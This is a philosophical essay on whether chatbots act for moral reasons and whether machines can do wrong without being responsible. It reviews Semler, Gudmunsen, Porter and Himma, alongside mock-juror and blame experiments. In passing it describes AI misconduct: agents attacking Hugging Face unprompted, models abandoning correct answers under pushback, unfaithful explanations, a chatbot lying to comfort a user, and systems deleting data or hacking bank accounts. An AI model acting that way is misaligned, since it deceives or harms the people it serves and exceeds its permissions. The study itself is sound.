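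Chatbots now give sensible answers to many requests of this kind, so the argument cannot depend on chatbots failing at them. They were trained on far more language than the octopus overheard, including a great deal about sticks and rope. David Chalmers argues that a being without senses could think about the world, because it learned language from people who are in contact with things. Semler replies that this shows only that such a being is possible, not that a system that predicts text can think.

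Goldstein and Levinstein list five conditions on mental representation and argue that language models meet all of them. For example, the representations must carry information, affect behaviour and take part in something like ordinary reasoning. Semler focuses on the reasoning condition. In one experiment that Goldstein and Levinstein rely on, GPT-4 resembled people in how it judged whether an unusual object counted as a mop, based on its shape, its use and why someone had made it. Semler is right that the experiment, which covered only mops, pencils and whistles, is a small basis for a claim about understanding the world, but this is a reason to run more experiments, not to assume that language models lack that understanding.

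Gudmunsen thinks AI systems easily meet the representationalist's conditions. He relies on Fred Dretske's idea that beliefs are internal maps by which we steer. A wolf forms such a map when it combines what it sees, hears and smells into a representation of a crippled caribou. Gudmunsen thinks artificial systems also gather information, combine it and act on the result. He accepts one exception. If an internal state gets its content from its evolutionary history, artificial systems don't meet the conditions, because they have no such history.

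### Which premises have aged?

Formosa, Hipólito and Montefiore (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and the Relationship between Agency, Autonomy, and Moral Patiency*, reach an even more negative conclusion than Semler. They think current AI systems lack basic agency, which a bacterium has because it adjusts to its surroundings to survive. Autonomous agency requires much more, including setting one's own goals, having worthwhile options and being able to revise one's values. A moral agent must also be able to guide its behaviour by moral requirements.

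Some of the factual claims in these arguments are out of date. Semler cited evidence from 2023 that language models struggled to use tools such as calculators, but the agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 clearly used tools well. She also cited models that failed at long multiplication, or at two-step questions such as "Who is the mother of the singer of 'Superstition'?" Today's leading models can usually do both. Her more general warning, that a model can pass a test by using shortcuts, still applies.

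Other claims are still true but support less than they did. Semler observes that a model's weights are normally fixed after training. Her example is AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself. If the rules changed, it would keep playing by the old ones however often it lost. A chatbot's weights are usually fixed too, but it can apply a new rule as soon as we explain it. Many agents also save notes and read them in later sessions, so they keep some of what they learned. And a man whose brain injury stops him forming new long-term memories still believes that Paris is in France, so the ability to form such memories cannot be necessary for having beliefs.

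Formosa and colleagues say that AI systems stay within the rigid limits of objectives that people have programmed. This is no longer true of the steps that agents take, since nobody had told the agents to attack Hugging Face. It may still be true of the ultimate objectives that training gave them, but a bacterium did not choose survival as its goal either. Formosa and colleagues could reply that the bacterium's goal is its own because it has to keep itself alive, which is much like Barandiaran and colleagues' metabolic requirement. But it is unclear why something would have to keep itself alive to act for the sake of someone else.

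The claim that AI systems cannot critically revise their values is the least outdated. Formosa and colleagues compare the systems to people who grew up under severe oppression and absorbed values that others imposed on them. The comparison is apt, but people in that position can still act for moral reasons. A girl whose family taught her never to question her father can still comfort her sister because her sister is sad. So a system's lack of autonomy may count against its being morally responsible without showing that it cannot act for moral reasons in Porter's sense.

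Formosa and colleagues leave room for a future system with limited moral agency and no consciousness. They illustrate Moor's explicit ethical agents with a toaster that turns on a warning light because it has worked out that it ought to warn people. Even this toaster would do too little to count as a moral agent, because a moral agent would have to deliberate well in many new kinds of situation. They think the most promising approach to building one combines learning from examples with following ethical principles. Developers already do something similar when they train a model on human writing and then score its replies against written principles, but this does not show that the model deliberates.

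Some arguments that AI systems don't act for moral reasons do not depend on how well the systems perform. In *Why Machines Can't Be Moral*, Passamonti (2024) relies on Alan Turing's proof that no program can determine, for every program and input, whether the program will eventually stop. Passamonti infers that we cannot guarantee that a machine that learned its morality from examples will always reach a moral decision. But people sometimes fail to reach one too, and a designer could make the machine choose the safest option if it has not decided within a set time.

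### Is it only trying to please people?

In another chapter, Semler sets aside mental states and asks whether chatbots are morally competent. She grants that they have a rudimentary sensitivity to moral considerations, since they often detect racism or an intention to cause harm without anyone pointing it out. But she denies that they treat these things as moral reasons.

She compares a chatbot to a man who keeps a sexist joke to himself because he knows the women in the room would stop talking to him. His reason isn't a moral one. Similarly, she says, a chatbot refuses to produce sexist text only because it predicts that people would rate such text badly. If the people who ranked its replies had preferred sexist ones, it would have learned to produce those.

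This comparison misdescribes how a chatbot normally works. The man has the women's reaction in mind when he decides to keep quiet. The ratings shape a chatbot's weights during training, but it does not usually calculate a rating when it answers. A better comparison would be a man whose parents praised him for being kind, and who now keeps quiet because the joke would humiliate someone. The praise explains how he came to care, just as the survival of Ines's ancestors may explain how she came to care. If his parents had rewarded cruelty, he might have become cruel, but that does not make his actual reason selfish.

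Semler anticipates a comparison with children, who also start by responding to praise and scolding. She replies that children later learn to reflect on moral principles, and she sees no way for training on human feedback to produce this ability. Chatbots can write criticisms of the values their developers gave them, but it is less clear whether such a criticism would change what the chatbot does, as a teenager may stop eating meat after concluding that her parents were wrong about animals. It sometimes might within one conversation, but it would not normally alter the model's weights.

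So the way a chatbot learned does not show whether its reasons are moral, selfish or concerned with approval. The chatbot might warn the woman because her father could bleed, or because warnings usually follow the word "warfarin" in the text it learned from.

### A machine that copies people's decisions

Gudmunsen (2023) thinks that the AI systems of the time did not respond to moral reasons consistently enough to count as moral agents. He contrasts them with a workers' union, which can respond to moral reasons because its members can. He thinks that a machine could in principle become responsive enough, but that it would then face a different problem.

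Gudmunsen imagines the Moral Decision Machine, which has a database of human decisions from hundreds of years, along with the facts of each situation. When it has to act, it finds a past situation that matches its own in every relevant respect and does what the person did then. During a siege, for instance, it might copy a patient hostage negotiator. If the hostage-taker refused to surrender, the facts would have changed, so the machine would look for a new match and might copy a much more aggressive negotiator. Gudmunsen admits that this would be erratic, but thinks the machine would respond to moral reasons about as well as people do, without anybody writing morality down as rules.

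He says that the machine acts for the same reasons as the people it copies, even if it cannot identify them, but this is doubtful. Suppose it matches the dangerous prescription to Colin's refusal, which was due to the inspector's visit. The machine will also refuse, but it will have copied only the refusal, not a concern for the patient. The machine also cannot learn from the database which facts are relevant. If the designers decide that a patient's other medicines matter and his surname does not, they are making much of the moral judgement themselves.

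Gudmunsen himself denies that the machine is a moral agent, because it defers to others on every moral question. He takes an example from Alison Hills, in which a woman called Eleanor decides that eating meat is wrong just because a trustworthy friend says so. Hills thinks the trouble is that Eleanor lacks moral understanding, so she might not realise, for example, that eating chicken is wrong too. Gudmunsen prefers Andreas Mogensen's explanation that the belief does not express Eleanor's own values. If so, an agent that always defers is not autonomous, and Gudmunsen thinks it therefore cannot be responsible or a moral agent in his sense.

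Semler extends this worry to machines that learn from people's feedback, and calls language models a borderline case. They draw on the writing of millions of people who disagree with one another, whereas the Moral Decision Machine looks up what one person did. Most people also get their first moral views from others. Evidence on whether a model can resist bad advice would help decide the case. Semler cites an experiment in which language models often gave up correct answers when a user objected, even if the objection was invalid. If a chatbot withdrew its warning about ibuprofen because the woman insisted that her father was tough, its deference would be especially worrying.

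Gudmunsen thinks that design can undermine a machine's autonomy even when the machine does not defer to anyone. On his account, an agent does not act autonomously if the causal source of its action is something another agent did. The causal source is, roughly, the earlier cause on which the action most reliably depends. A robot is therefore not autonomous if its designer's choices are the causal source of everything it does. He thinks designers could avoid this by letting artificial organisms evolve, so that the main source of their behaviour would be selection rather than anyone's decision.

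Gudmunsen argues that AI systems normally cannot be both autonomous and responsive to moral reasons, because they get their responsiveness from people. This argument is mainly about responsibility. A robot nurse that catches a falling patient because he would otherwise be hurt may still be acting for a moral reason, even if an engineer carefully planned that response.

### The case for saying yes

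None of these philosophers claims that today's chatbots act for moral reasons, but we can build a case from the more optimistic arguments:

1. The chatbot has an internal state that carries the information that the father could bleed.
2. This state helps to produce the warning, and the chatbot would not give the warning if there were no such danger.
3. The danger to the father is a moral reason, because it concerns somebody's welfare.
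4. A system that does something because of a moral reason acts for that reason, at least in a minimal sense.

Goldstein and Levinstein's work supports the first premise. So does an argument from Lederman and Mahowald, who asked ChatGPT to invent a new name for a historical figure and state facts about him under that name. It called Robespierre "Marion Starlight" and used the name consistently. Lederman and Mahowald think the simplest explanation is that ChatGPT intended the name to refer to Robespierre. Semler replies that it could have been continuing a familiar kind of guessing game. That may explain why it did what they asked, but it still had to keep track of who Marion Starlight was to get the facts right.

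Patrick Butlin's work supports the fourth premise. He argues that a system can act for reasons in a minimal sense without having desires, but that it must learn what tends to follow from its actions and choose among them by looking several steps ahead. Semler seems to be mistaken in treating training on human feedback as an example, because the reward model used in that process predicts how people will rate a reply, not what will happen next. An agent that compares the likely results of several plans before choosing one is a better candidate.

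The fourth premise is too weak as it stands. The thermostat in a baby's incubator has a state that carries information about the temperature, turns on the heater because of that state, and keeps the baby alive, but it does not act for a moral reason. The obvious difference is that the thermostat can respond to only one kind of danger, and in only one way. A chatbot can also weigh the bleeding against the pain in the father's knee, suggest another painkiller, and notice that he might be tempted to hide his symptoms. So the case that chatbots act for moral reasons depends on whether they respond to people's welfare across a wide range of situations, and whether they do so because of the facts that matter morally.

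### Do the answers change when the moral facts change?

We can test this by changing a case. If the danger to the father produces the warning, removing the danger should remove the warning, even if the wording of the case hardly changes. Rewording the case without changing the facts should make no difference.

The researchers behind *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (2025) made small changes in wording that altered the meaning. They took 30 short moral scenarios from earlier studies and wrote a similar-looking version of each. In one, a person who cuts off an elder's beard to shame him became a person who cuts it off to shave him. People and GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, then rated the morality of what the person did. In another pair, the person always pays off debts before buying either things for themselves or food for their children:

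| What the person puts off buying | Mean human rating | Mean GPT-4o-mini rating |
|---|---|---|
| Things for themselves | 2.56 | 3.70 |
| Food for their children | −0.32 | 3.81 |

The average human rating fell by 2.88 points, while the model's rose by 0.11. The model seems to have responded to the person's financial prudence but not to the hungry children. People also disagreed more about the second version, and the model did not reproduce this. The standard deviation rose from 1.46 to 2.34 for the human ratings but fell from 0.14 to 0.06 for the model's.

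This is good evidence that GPT-4o-mini did not respond to an important moral reason in this case, but one pair does not show how often that happens, and larger models may do better. The average human rating can also be wrong. If a model's rating differed from it because the model's rating accounted for a victim whom people had overlooked, that would count in the model's favour.

Semler also cites evidence that chatbots can respond to changes that should not matter, such as rewording that keeps the same meaning. A model could both ignore the children when they matter and react to irrelevant phrasing. Ines might occasionally make the same mistakes when tired, but if she made them regularly, we would doubt that she was thinking about her patients.

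### What produces the answer?

Researchers can also intervene inside a model, which they can hardly do with Ines. *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models* (2026) examines seven models with openly available weights, each in a basic version and a version trained to follow instructions, for a total of 14. The models have up to 14 billion weights. The researchers used 73 pairs of moral prompts, and 32 descriptive pairs as controls. The moral prompts end in "is morally", so that the next word gives a verdict. For example, a model might complete "Stealing medicine for a dying child is morally" with "justified" or "wrong".

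The researchers then looked for attention heads that affected the verdict. Attention heads are components that pass information from one part of a text to another. The researchers copied a head's output from one version of a pair into the model's processing of the other version and checked whether the answer changed. In every model, it changed for some heads. This is better evidence than a correlation because the researchers changed the answer by changing the component.

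But a head that affects a moral verdict might be responding to the word "morally" rather than to the dying child. So the researchers also showed each case without that word, ending the prompt at "is". A head that tracks the moral difference between two cases should respond to it in both versions. A head that matters only when "morally" is there may be responding to the word itself or to the request for a verdict. Similarly, finding the brain cells that affected Colin's refusal would not show that they had anything to do with bleeding.

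The reasons a model gives are less direct evidence. In 2023, researchers at Microsoft gave language models the Defining Issues Test, in which someone resolves moral dilemmas and then picks the most important considerations. GPT-4 did about as well as graduate students. Semler replies that GPT-4's training text probably included discussions of the theory behind the test, and that being able to list good reasons does not show that those reasons produced the answer. Colin, for example, could tell his customer about the bleeding and still be refusing only because of the inspector.

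Semler also cites Turpin and colleagues, who tested whether models' explanations could be trusted. They put something in the prompt that biased the models' answers, and the explanations did not mention it. This makes Moor's proposal to judge a machine's ethical competence by its justifications look risky. Semler acknowledges that people also invent reasons after the fact, but she thinks we have plenty of other evidence that people can respond to moral reasons. The experiment tested earlier models and does not show that a model's stated reasons are always false.

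If a future chatbot did well on all these tests, its warnings would depend on the danger to the father, not on the wording. Researchers could trace them to a state that carried information about the danger, and the chatbot would cite what had made the difference when explaining its warnings. We would then have excellent evidence that it warned the woman because her father could bleed, in the sense that the danger caused the warning in the right sort of way. Someone who thinks that such states can be beliefs and desires could reasonably conclude that it acted for a moral reason. Véliz could accept every result and still deny this on the grounds that the chatbot has never felt anything.

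## Can an agent act wrongly without being responsible?

Suppose that a future chatbot acts for moral reasons. A lonely man tells it every evening that his daughter no longer speaks to him. One night he is miserable, and to comfort him the chatbot lies that she has written to say she forgives him. If a nurse told this lie, most people would think it wrong and would blame her for it. Philosophers disagree about whether the chatbot could have done wrong without being responsible.

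### Are moral agents always accountable?

Himma holds in *Artificial Agency, Consciousness, and the Criteria for Moral Agency* that moral agents are by definition accountable for what they do. A moral agent has duties, so moral standards ought to guide its behaviour and we can evaluate it by them. Himma infers that anything subject to those standards is accountable under them, and regards this as a fairly uncontroversial point about what "moral agent" means. If he is right, the chatbot either did wrong and is accountable for it, or did nothing wrong.

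Himma holds that a moral agent needs two capacities. The first is the ability to choose freely, which a man lacks if someone has injected him with a drug that makes him uncontrollably angry. The second is knowing right from wrong, which involves having moral concepts, understanding basic principles, recognizing which facts make a principle relevant, and applying it correctly in clear cases. To have this second capacity, the chatbot would have to know what "wrong" means and that deceiving people is usually wrong, notice that inventing a letter is deception, and conclude that it should not invent one.

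Himma thinks that both capacities require consciousness, and that it is irrational to praise or censure something that cannot feel pride or shame. But this is only a reason not to censure the chatbot, and the man's daughter could accept it and still say that the lie was wrong.

Himma's argument is weakest where it moves from evaluating behaviour to holding someone accountable for it. A teacher can find that a new pupil's essay breaks the school's plagiarism rules before she knows whether the pupil had heard of them. Anyone who wants to separate wrongness from responsibility can say that moral standards work the same way.

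### Semler's two kinds of moral agent

Semler separates wrongness from responsibility by distinguishing two kinds of moral agent. A deontic moral agent is one whose actions can be morally wrong. A responsible moral agent can also deserve blame for acting wrongly. An agent can be deontic without being responsible, but not the other way round. Semler uses "responsibility" to mean accountability, and she allows that weaker kinds of responsibility, such as attributability, might apply to agents that are merely deontic.

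A deontic moral agent must be able to act intentionally, which excludes the ice that makes a pedestrian slip. It must also have moral concepts. A lion acts when it kills a gazelle, but Semler thinks the killing is not wrong, because the lion has no concept of wrongness. Following moral rules without having these concepts is not enough. Semler gives the example of a toddler who shares his toys only so that other children will play with him, and who would keep them to himself if that got him more playtime.

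Semler says it would be unfair to hold agents to moral standards if they lacked the moral concepts to understand what those standards demand. But unfairness is usually a reason not to blame someone. If it also determined who can act wrongly, it might exclude agents whom Semler wants to include, since holding people to standards they can state but cannot respond to seems just as unfair.

To be responsible, an agent must also be responsive to moral reasons and have moral understanding. Semler links these to control and knowledge, the two traditional conditions of responsibility. She applies the second requirement to Mark Twain's Huckleberry Finn, who helps Jim escape from slavery although he has grown up believing that he ought to turn Jim in. Nomy Arpaly thinks that Huck responds to the features that make helping Jim right, and is responsible for doing so. Semler agrees that he responds to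 moral reasons, but denies that he is praiseworthy, because he does not understand enough about morality. Many readers admire Huck for helping Jim even though he expects to go to hell for it. If their admiration is justified, responsibility requires less understanding than Semler thinks.

She gives four examples of agents that may be able to act wrongly without being responsible:

- Lennie, in John Steinbeck's *Of Mice and Men*, has a serious cognitive impairment. He kills animals, and later a woman, without meaning to, but he knows to some extent that he has done wrong.
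- Psychopaths may know which actions are wrong without fully appreciating the reasons against them. Semler admits that the evidence about psychopaths is mixed.
- Children past the toddler stage, such as a girl called Suzie who punches a classmate, have moral concepts but do not yet understand morality well.
- Some animals might belong here too, if they have moral concepts. This is her most controversial example.

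Semler takes the example of Lennie from Michael McKenna, who also treats morally responsible agents as a subset of moral agents. She adds a defence of this division and an account of the capacities behind it, but does not adopt his further links between moral agents and moral patients. Brey draws the line elsewhere, saying that we do not normally see young children or adults who cannot tell right from wrong as moral agents.

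Suzie is a better example than Lennie, because she meant to punch her classmate and knows that people shouldn't hit each other. When Lennie accidentally kills his puppy, his great fear is that his friend George will not let him look after the rabbits on the farm they hope to buy. This makes him rather like the toddler who shares his toys to get more playtime, whom Semler does not count as a moral agent. We might also regard the woman's death as a terrible accident rather than a wrong.

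### The man who stole a dog

Semler argues that an agent can act wrongly without being responsible for it. She imagines that a man called Kanav steals his coworker's dog, and that we then learn someone forced him to do it. She thinks it would be reasonable not to hold him responsible, but unreasonable to stop calling the theft wrong. She infers that if an agent can do wrong on one occasion without being responsible, there could be agents that can do wrong but can never be responsible for it.

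Whether the theft was wrong depends on the threat. If someone was going to kill Kanav's son unless he took the dog, taking it may well have been the right thing to do. He would then have a justification and would not need an excuse. The example would be clearer if the threat had made him kill his coworker. Many people would say that this was wrong and still be reluctant to blame him.

Even so, it is a big step from this one action to a merely deontic agent, which would never be responsible for what it does. Kanav is generally responsible for his actions and has an excuse on this occasion. An opponent could say that only generally responsible agents can do wrong, although excuses sometimes free them from responsibility. Semler replies that this makes the simpler capacity for moral action depend on a more sophisticated one that the agent is not exercising.

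But such dependence is not unusual. A drunk man who writes "recieve" has misspelt a word, while a baby who happens to trace the same shapes has not. The man is not exercising his ability to spell, but his marks count as a mistake partly because he has that ability. So Semler cannot reject the opponent's view just because it makes one capacity depend on another. The best evidence for her distinction is our reaction to people like Suzie.

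### Is it only partial responsibility?

One might object that Suzie is partly responsible for the punch. If responsibility comes in degrees, then children, psychopaths and cognitively impaired adults may have less of it than other people, and we would not need a separate category for them.

Semler agrees that responsibility comes in degrees and that an action can be partly right, for instance if it is right in some ways and wrong in others. But she thinks there are no degrees of being the sort of agent whose actions can be right or wrong. If so, being able to do wrong is not the same as being slightly responsible, because only the second comes in degrees.

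This answer shows that the two concepts differ, but not that one ever applies without the other. A number can be far above zero or only slightly above it, while being positive has no degrees, yet every positive number is above zero. Similarly, every agent that can do wrong might be at least a little responsible. To show otherwise, Semler needs an example of an agent that can do wrong but is not responsible at all. Suzie may not be one, since most parents would say that a seven-year-old who punches someone is somewhat responsible.

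A machine might be a better example than any child of an agent that can act wrongly without being responsible. A child like Suzie develops responsiveness and understanding along with her moral concepts, so by the time she clearly has the concept of wrongness, she probably has some of the other abilities that responsibility requires. An engineer could perhaps give a machine moral concepts without giving it any ability to respond to moral reasons.

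### Is "wrong" only a manner of speaking?

Someone could accept that Suzie is not responsible but also deny that she did wrong. On this view, the lower category contains no moral agents, and we seem to recognise it only because we use the word "wrong" loosely.

We do apply "wrong" to things that are not moral agents. When a computer malfunctions, we might say it is doing the wrong thing, but we mean only that it is not working as it should. We also call states of the world good or bad. Semler compares a world of a million happy people with a world of a million unhappy people. The happy world is better, but nothing is morally wrong until someone brings about the unhappy world instead. She therefore distinguishes judging how good an outcome is from judging an action.

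Another suggestion is that we call a child's punch wrong to teach her. Semler replies that we say the same about Suzie, who does not exist and so cannot learn. We also say that psychopaths and severely impaired adults act wrongly, even when we know that saying so will not improve them.

The reply about psychopaths is the stronger one. People can follow a practice out of habit even when it no longer serves its purpose, so we might call an imaginary child's punch wrong only because we are used to correcting real children. It is much harder to believe that people are practising moral education when they say it was wrong of a psychopath to torture someone. However, many people would also blame the psychopath, so their judgement that he did wrong is not clear evidence that they recognise wrongdoing without responsibility.

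### Kind animals

The philosopher Mark Rowlands argues that some animals are "moral subjects", meaning that they are sometimes motivated to act by moral reasons, but he reserves the term "moral agent" for beings that are responsible for what they do. A dog that stays beside an injured child out of concern could be a moral subject even if it has no concept of right or wrong.

Rowlands's category resembles Semler's, but it concerns what can move an agent to act rather than which agents can do wrong. If the dog ignored the child and ran off after a squirrel, we could think that concern for the child would have been a moral reason to stay and still find it odd to say that the dog did wrong. Rowlands's claim about kindness does not depend on whether the dog did wrong. So even if a machine helped people out of something like concern, that would not settle whether it did wrong when it failed to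 help them.

### Would Porter's artificial moral agents be responsible?

Porter thinks small children can be moral agents without having the rational control and awareness that responsibility requires. The driverless car Myrtle, which stops for a woman lying on the pavement, could also be a moral agent without being responsible. Porter then asks what would make the car responsible.

She again draws on William Bechtel to explain control. He held that a system controls its responses to the extent that they result from how it has adapted to its surroundings. She explains awareness using his account of when information has meaning for a system. She adds that if the car had learned to help people to its own detriment, this would express its own "non-human understanding" that their needs matter.

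Bechtel's kind of control is easy to have. An urban fox that has learned to unlatch dustbins has it, because the fox's behaviour results from adapting to its surroundings, but nobody thinks the fox is to blame for the mess. Porter's account of awareness raises another problem. She has already argued that the car is a moral agent because it has learned to help others even when this puts it at a disadvantage. If the same behaviour also shows the understanding that responsibility requires, there is very little difference between being a moral agent and being a responsible one, and a small child who has learned to give up her turn on the swing might be responsible too.

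Porter also appeals to how people would react. The woman on the pavement might be grateful to the car, and someone it drove past might resent that it had helped others but not her. P. F. Strawson thought such attitudes belong to our dealings with people we regard as responsible. Porter argues that if we came to feel them regularly and predictably because of how these systems responded to us, we could legitimately regard the systems as responsible.

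Porter's argument is more plausible if people's feelings toward the car depend on why it stopped or drove on, since sailors have regularly felt grateful even to the boats that brought them home. People might stop resenting the car once they learned that mud had covered its camera, just as they stop resenting a friend who walked past them without her glasses. That would show that they distinguish failing to notice someone from lacking regard for her, but it would leave open whether the car was capable of regard.

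Porter concludes only that such machines would be marginally responsible. She borrows the idea from David Shoemaker, who applies it to people with conditions such as clinical depression, psychopathy or dementia, for whom some responses seem appropriate and others do not. Gratitude and resentment towards the car might be appropriate, but disdain, pity, and anger meant to make it fully aware of what it had done might not be, because it would lack empathy and conscious experience. Retraining it could make sense, but a punishment that works by making the recipient suffer would not. Porter thinks a marginally responsible machine could share responsibility with the people who delegated the task to it.

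### Where the accounts disagree

The table applies four of these accounts to a toddler who comforts a crying friend out of sympathy but has no concept of right and wrong, and to a psychopath who can tell right from wrong but is never motivated by moral reasons. Some entries in the last two columns are inferred from the account rather than stated by its author.

| Account | What an agent needs below the level of responsibility | What responsibility requires | The toddler | The psychopath |
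|---|---|---|---|---|
| Himma | No separate level | Free choice and knowledge of right and wrong | Not a moral agent | Responsible, if he chooses freely |
| Brey | No separate level | A developed capacity for moral reasoning, judgement and action | Not a moral agent | Unclear |
| Semler | Intentional action and moral concepts | Also responsiveness to moral reasons, and moral understanding | Not a moral agent | Can act wrongly but is not responsible |
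| Porter | Acting for moral reasons | Also rational control and awareness | A moral agent but not responsible | Not a moral agent |

Semler and Porter both distinguish two levels of moral agency, but Semler's lower level includes the psychopath and excludes the toddler, whereas Porter's does the reverse. So we cannot assume that Semler's deontic moral agents are the same as Porter's Sense-2 moral agents.

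Semler and Porter differ mainly over moral concepts, which Semler requires even at the level below responsibility and Porter does not. Both require full reasons-responsiveness, which involves control over one's conduct, only for responsibility. At the lower level, Porter requires only that an agent can act for a moral reason, as the toddler does, and Semler says that having moral concepts already enables an agent to do this.

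Semler's remark about concepts creates a problem for her view of psychopaths. She says the psychopath has moral concepts but fails to see morally relevant facts as reasons. If so, it is hard to see how his concepts enable him to act for moral reasons. She could say that having moral concepts is necessary but not sufficient for acting for moral reasons. The psychopath would then still be a deontic moral agent, but some deontic moral agents would be unable to act for moral reasons, and her disagreement with Porter would be larger than it first appears.

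### A machine that knows what is wrong

Semler describes a chatbot that can sort rule violations into moral and conventional ones. When asked, it classifies breaking a promise as moral and shaking hands with the left hand as conventional, but it might not detect a broken promise that comes up in conversation. Semler thinks such a system could have moral concepts without being sensitive to moral considerations.

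Suppose a housing association uses such a system, which we can call the sorter, to arrange repairs. The sorter promises an old woman that someone will mend her boiler on Friday. On Thursday it finds that it can save money by sending the engineer elsewhere, so it does, and she spends a freezing weekend without heating. If asked, the sorter would have said that breaking a promise is a moral matter, but it never took this into account when it moved the engineer.

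If the sorter can act intentionally, it is a deontic moral agent on Semler's account, and what it did to the woman was wrong. But it is not responsible, because it is not responsive to moral reasons. On Porter's account, the sorter cannot act for moral reasons, so it is only a morally relevant agent, like the mosquito. Himma would also deny that it is a moral agent, since it cannot identify which facts make a moral principle relevant.

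The sorter is not to blame on any of these accounts. They differ over whether only the people who chose and deployed the system did wrong. If Semler is right, the sorter also did wrong but cannot be held responsible for it, which is how she thinks genuine responsibility gaps arise.

I would be cautious about crediting a system with the concept of a promise merely because it can sort the word correctly.

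The sorter's failure on Thursday is some evidence that it lacks the concept of a promise, because part of understanding promises is recognising when you are about to break one. Semler's own test for having a concept is whether an agent can use it in new combinations, and a system that only labels phrases might fail that test. The more failures of this kind we find, the less reason we have to call the sorter even a deontic moral agent.

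Conversely, Myrtle responds to people's needs but may have no concept of wrongness. If it drove past an injured man, Semler would have to say it had done nothing wrong.

### Whom do people blame when a machine does harm?

Semler often appeals to what we would say about a case, and Porter to how people would react to machines. Psychologists can test some of these claims by giving people a description of a harm and asking them to judge it.

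Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, asked 199 Americans to act as mock jurors. Each read two of four stories in which a generative AI system was involved in an accidental harm, such as a leaked manuscript or deleted company data. They then divided the fault by percentage among the victim, the company that deployed the system, the person who used it and the system itself. Of the 190 participants who passed the attention checks for both stories, 69 (36%) gave the system some of the fault in at least one story.

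Some participants treated the system as a separate wrongdoer. One gave it 65% of the fault for deleting important data without checking with anyone. Another gave it 35% but said it could delete the files only because the company's settings allowed it.

The researchers then told the participants that an AI system is not a legal person and cannot bear fault, and asked them to divide the fault again. If those who had blamed the system were really blaming the company behind it, we might expect them to give its share to the company. One participant had originally given 10% to the victim, 40% to the company, 35% to the user and 15% to the system. Scaling up the three remaining shares to fill the gap would give:

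victim: 100 × 10 ÷ 85 = 11.8%

company: 100 × 40 ÷ 85 = 47.1%

user: 100 × 35 ÷ 85 = 41.2%

The participant instead gave 25% to the victim, 30% to the company and 45% to the user, so the company's share fell. In 71 of the 97 cases where someone had blamed the system (73%), at least part of the system's share went to the victim or the user. But scaling up everyone's share proportionally would also produce this result. When Nguyen and colleagues allowed for that, the victim or the user still gained more than their proportional share in 26 of 95 cases (27%). So some participants who blamed the system were not simply blaming the company indirectly.

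The experiment measured legal fault. The researchers had trained the participants to look for a lack of care, a causal contribution and foreseeable harm, but did not ask them separately whether anyone had acted wrongly. A participant who assigned no fault to the system might have thought that it did nothing wrong, or that it acted wrongly but could not be at fault.

*Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026) describes an experiment in which participants judged a story about a user who asked an AI system to make money, which the system did by hacking bank accounts. Participants blamed the system more than the user and considered it more of a cause of the losses, perhaps because the user's request was innocent and the system chose the harmful means. The story had no human hacker, so the result does not show whether people blame a machine as much as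 they would blame a person for the same act.

Working with a machine can also increase the blame a person receives. In *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-Human teams* (2026), participants held a human more responsible for a bad outcome when the human's teammate was an AI than when it was another human. One explanation is that people do not think an AI can take a full share of responsibility. The two findings are compatible, because people can blame a machine more than an innocent user and still hold a human teammate responsible for more of what goes wrong.

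### Do people separate wrongness from blame?

Researchers have to ask about both wrongness and blame to find out whether people separate them. In their work on moral dilemmas, Scheutz and Malle asked whether the agent's action was morally wrong and, separately, how much blame the agent deserved.

Stuart and Kneer (2021), in *Guilty Artificial Minds*, also asked both questions and compared a human employee, a company and a robot that could make its own decisions. In their story, the agent, Jarvis, uses a fertiliser that pollutes the groundwater. Jarvis either knows about the pollution or does not, and the pollution either makes many people ill or, thanks to heavy rain, harms nobody. Each of the 513 participants read one of the 12 resulting versions and rated, from 1 to 7, how wrong the action was and how much blame Jarvis deserved.

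The researchers reported how much each factor mattered as partial eta squared, which is roughly the share of the variation in the ratings that a factor explains once the other factors are set aside:

| Factor | Wrongness | Blame |
|---|---|---|
| Whether Jarvis was a human, a company or a robot | 0.001 | 0.038 |
| Whether Jarvis knew about the pollution | 0.189 | 0.219 |
| Whether anyone came to harm | 0.018 | 0.002 |

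Whether Jarvis knew about the pollution affected participants' judgments far more than anything else. If Jarvis knew, they thought the action was wrong, and it made almost no difference whether Jarvis was a human, a company or a robot. The kind of agent had a small effect on blame. When people fell ill, participants blamed the robot less than the human or the company.

We would expect this pattern if people thought that a robot could do wrong as easily as a human but was less responsible for it. However, the difference in blame was small, and participants still blamed the robot. The difference also depended on the outcome. Participants blamed the robot less when it harmed people than when it harmed nobody, although this effect was only just statistically significant when the robot knew about the pollution (p = 0.047) and not significant when it did not (p = 0.078). Semler's distinction does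 not predict this effect, because a robot's capacity for responsibility cannot depend on whether its action happens to harm anyone.

Stuart and Kneer suggest, but do not conclude, that when there are victims, people look for a human who is really responsible and so play down the robot's part. If so, a low blame rating of the robot may partly reflect a wish to blame someone else.

People may also expect different things of robots. Malle and Scheutz, in *Which Robot Am I Thinking About?*, report three studies of a dilemma in which four people will die unless the agent sacrifices one. Participants blamed a human more for acting than for doing nothing, but blamed a robot more for doing nothing. Komatsu, Malle and Scheutz (2021), in *Blaming the Reluctant Robot*, found that people in Japan and the United States blamed robots more for failing to intervene. So people may blame a robot more or less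 than a human because they think the two ought to act differently, not because of a view about how responsible robots can be.

Evidence also conflicts on how much a machine's state of mind matters to people. *Why people judge humans differently from machines* (2022) describes an earlier set of more than 80 experiments, from which the researchers concluded that people judge machines by outcomes and humans more by intentions. In the fertiliser study, by contrast, what the robot knew mattered much more than whether anyone fell ill.

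These experiments can show how people use the words "wrong" and "blame", which bears on Semler's claim that we sincerely call some actions wrong without holding the agent responsible. But the fertiliser study is not a clean test of that claim, because participants may have been imagining a science-fiction robot that would be responsible for what it did. They were about as willing to say that the robot knew about the pollution as that the human did, and they did not say instead that it merely "had information". Adding an ordinary crop sprayer with a faulty sensor to the study would help. If people called what the sprayer did just as wrong, they would probably be using "wrong" to mean "bad". A version in which Jarvis was a ten-year-old would test Semler's claim more directly.

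No such result could show that a robot can do wrong or deserves blame. Stuart and Kneer accept that people might be mistaken about this, but argue that if blaming machines became widespread, it would eventually acquire moral and legal significance. Such blame could certainly change what happens to machines and their makers. Medieval courts tried pigs for killing children and had some hanged, but that did not make the pigs responsible.

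## Who is responsible when an autonomous system causes unforeseen harm?

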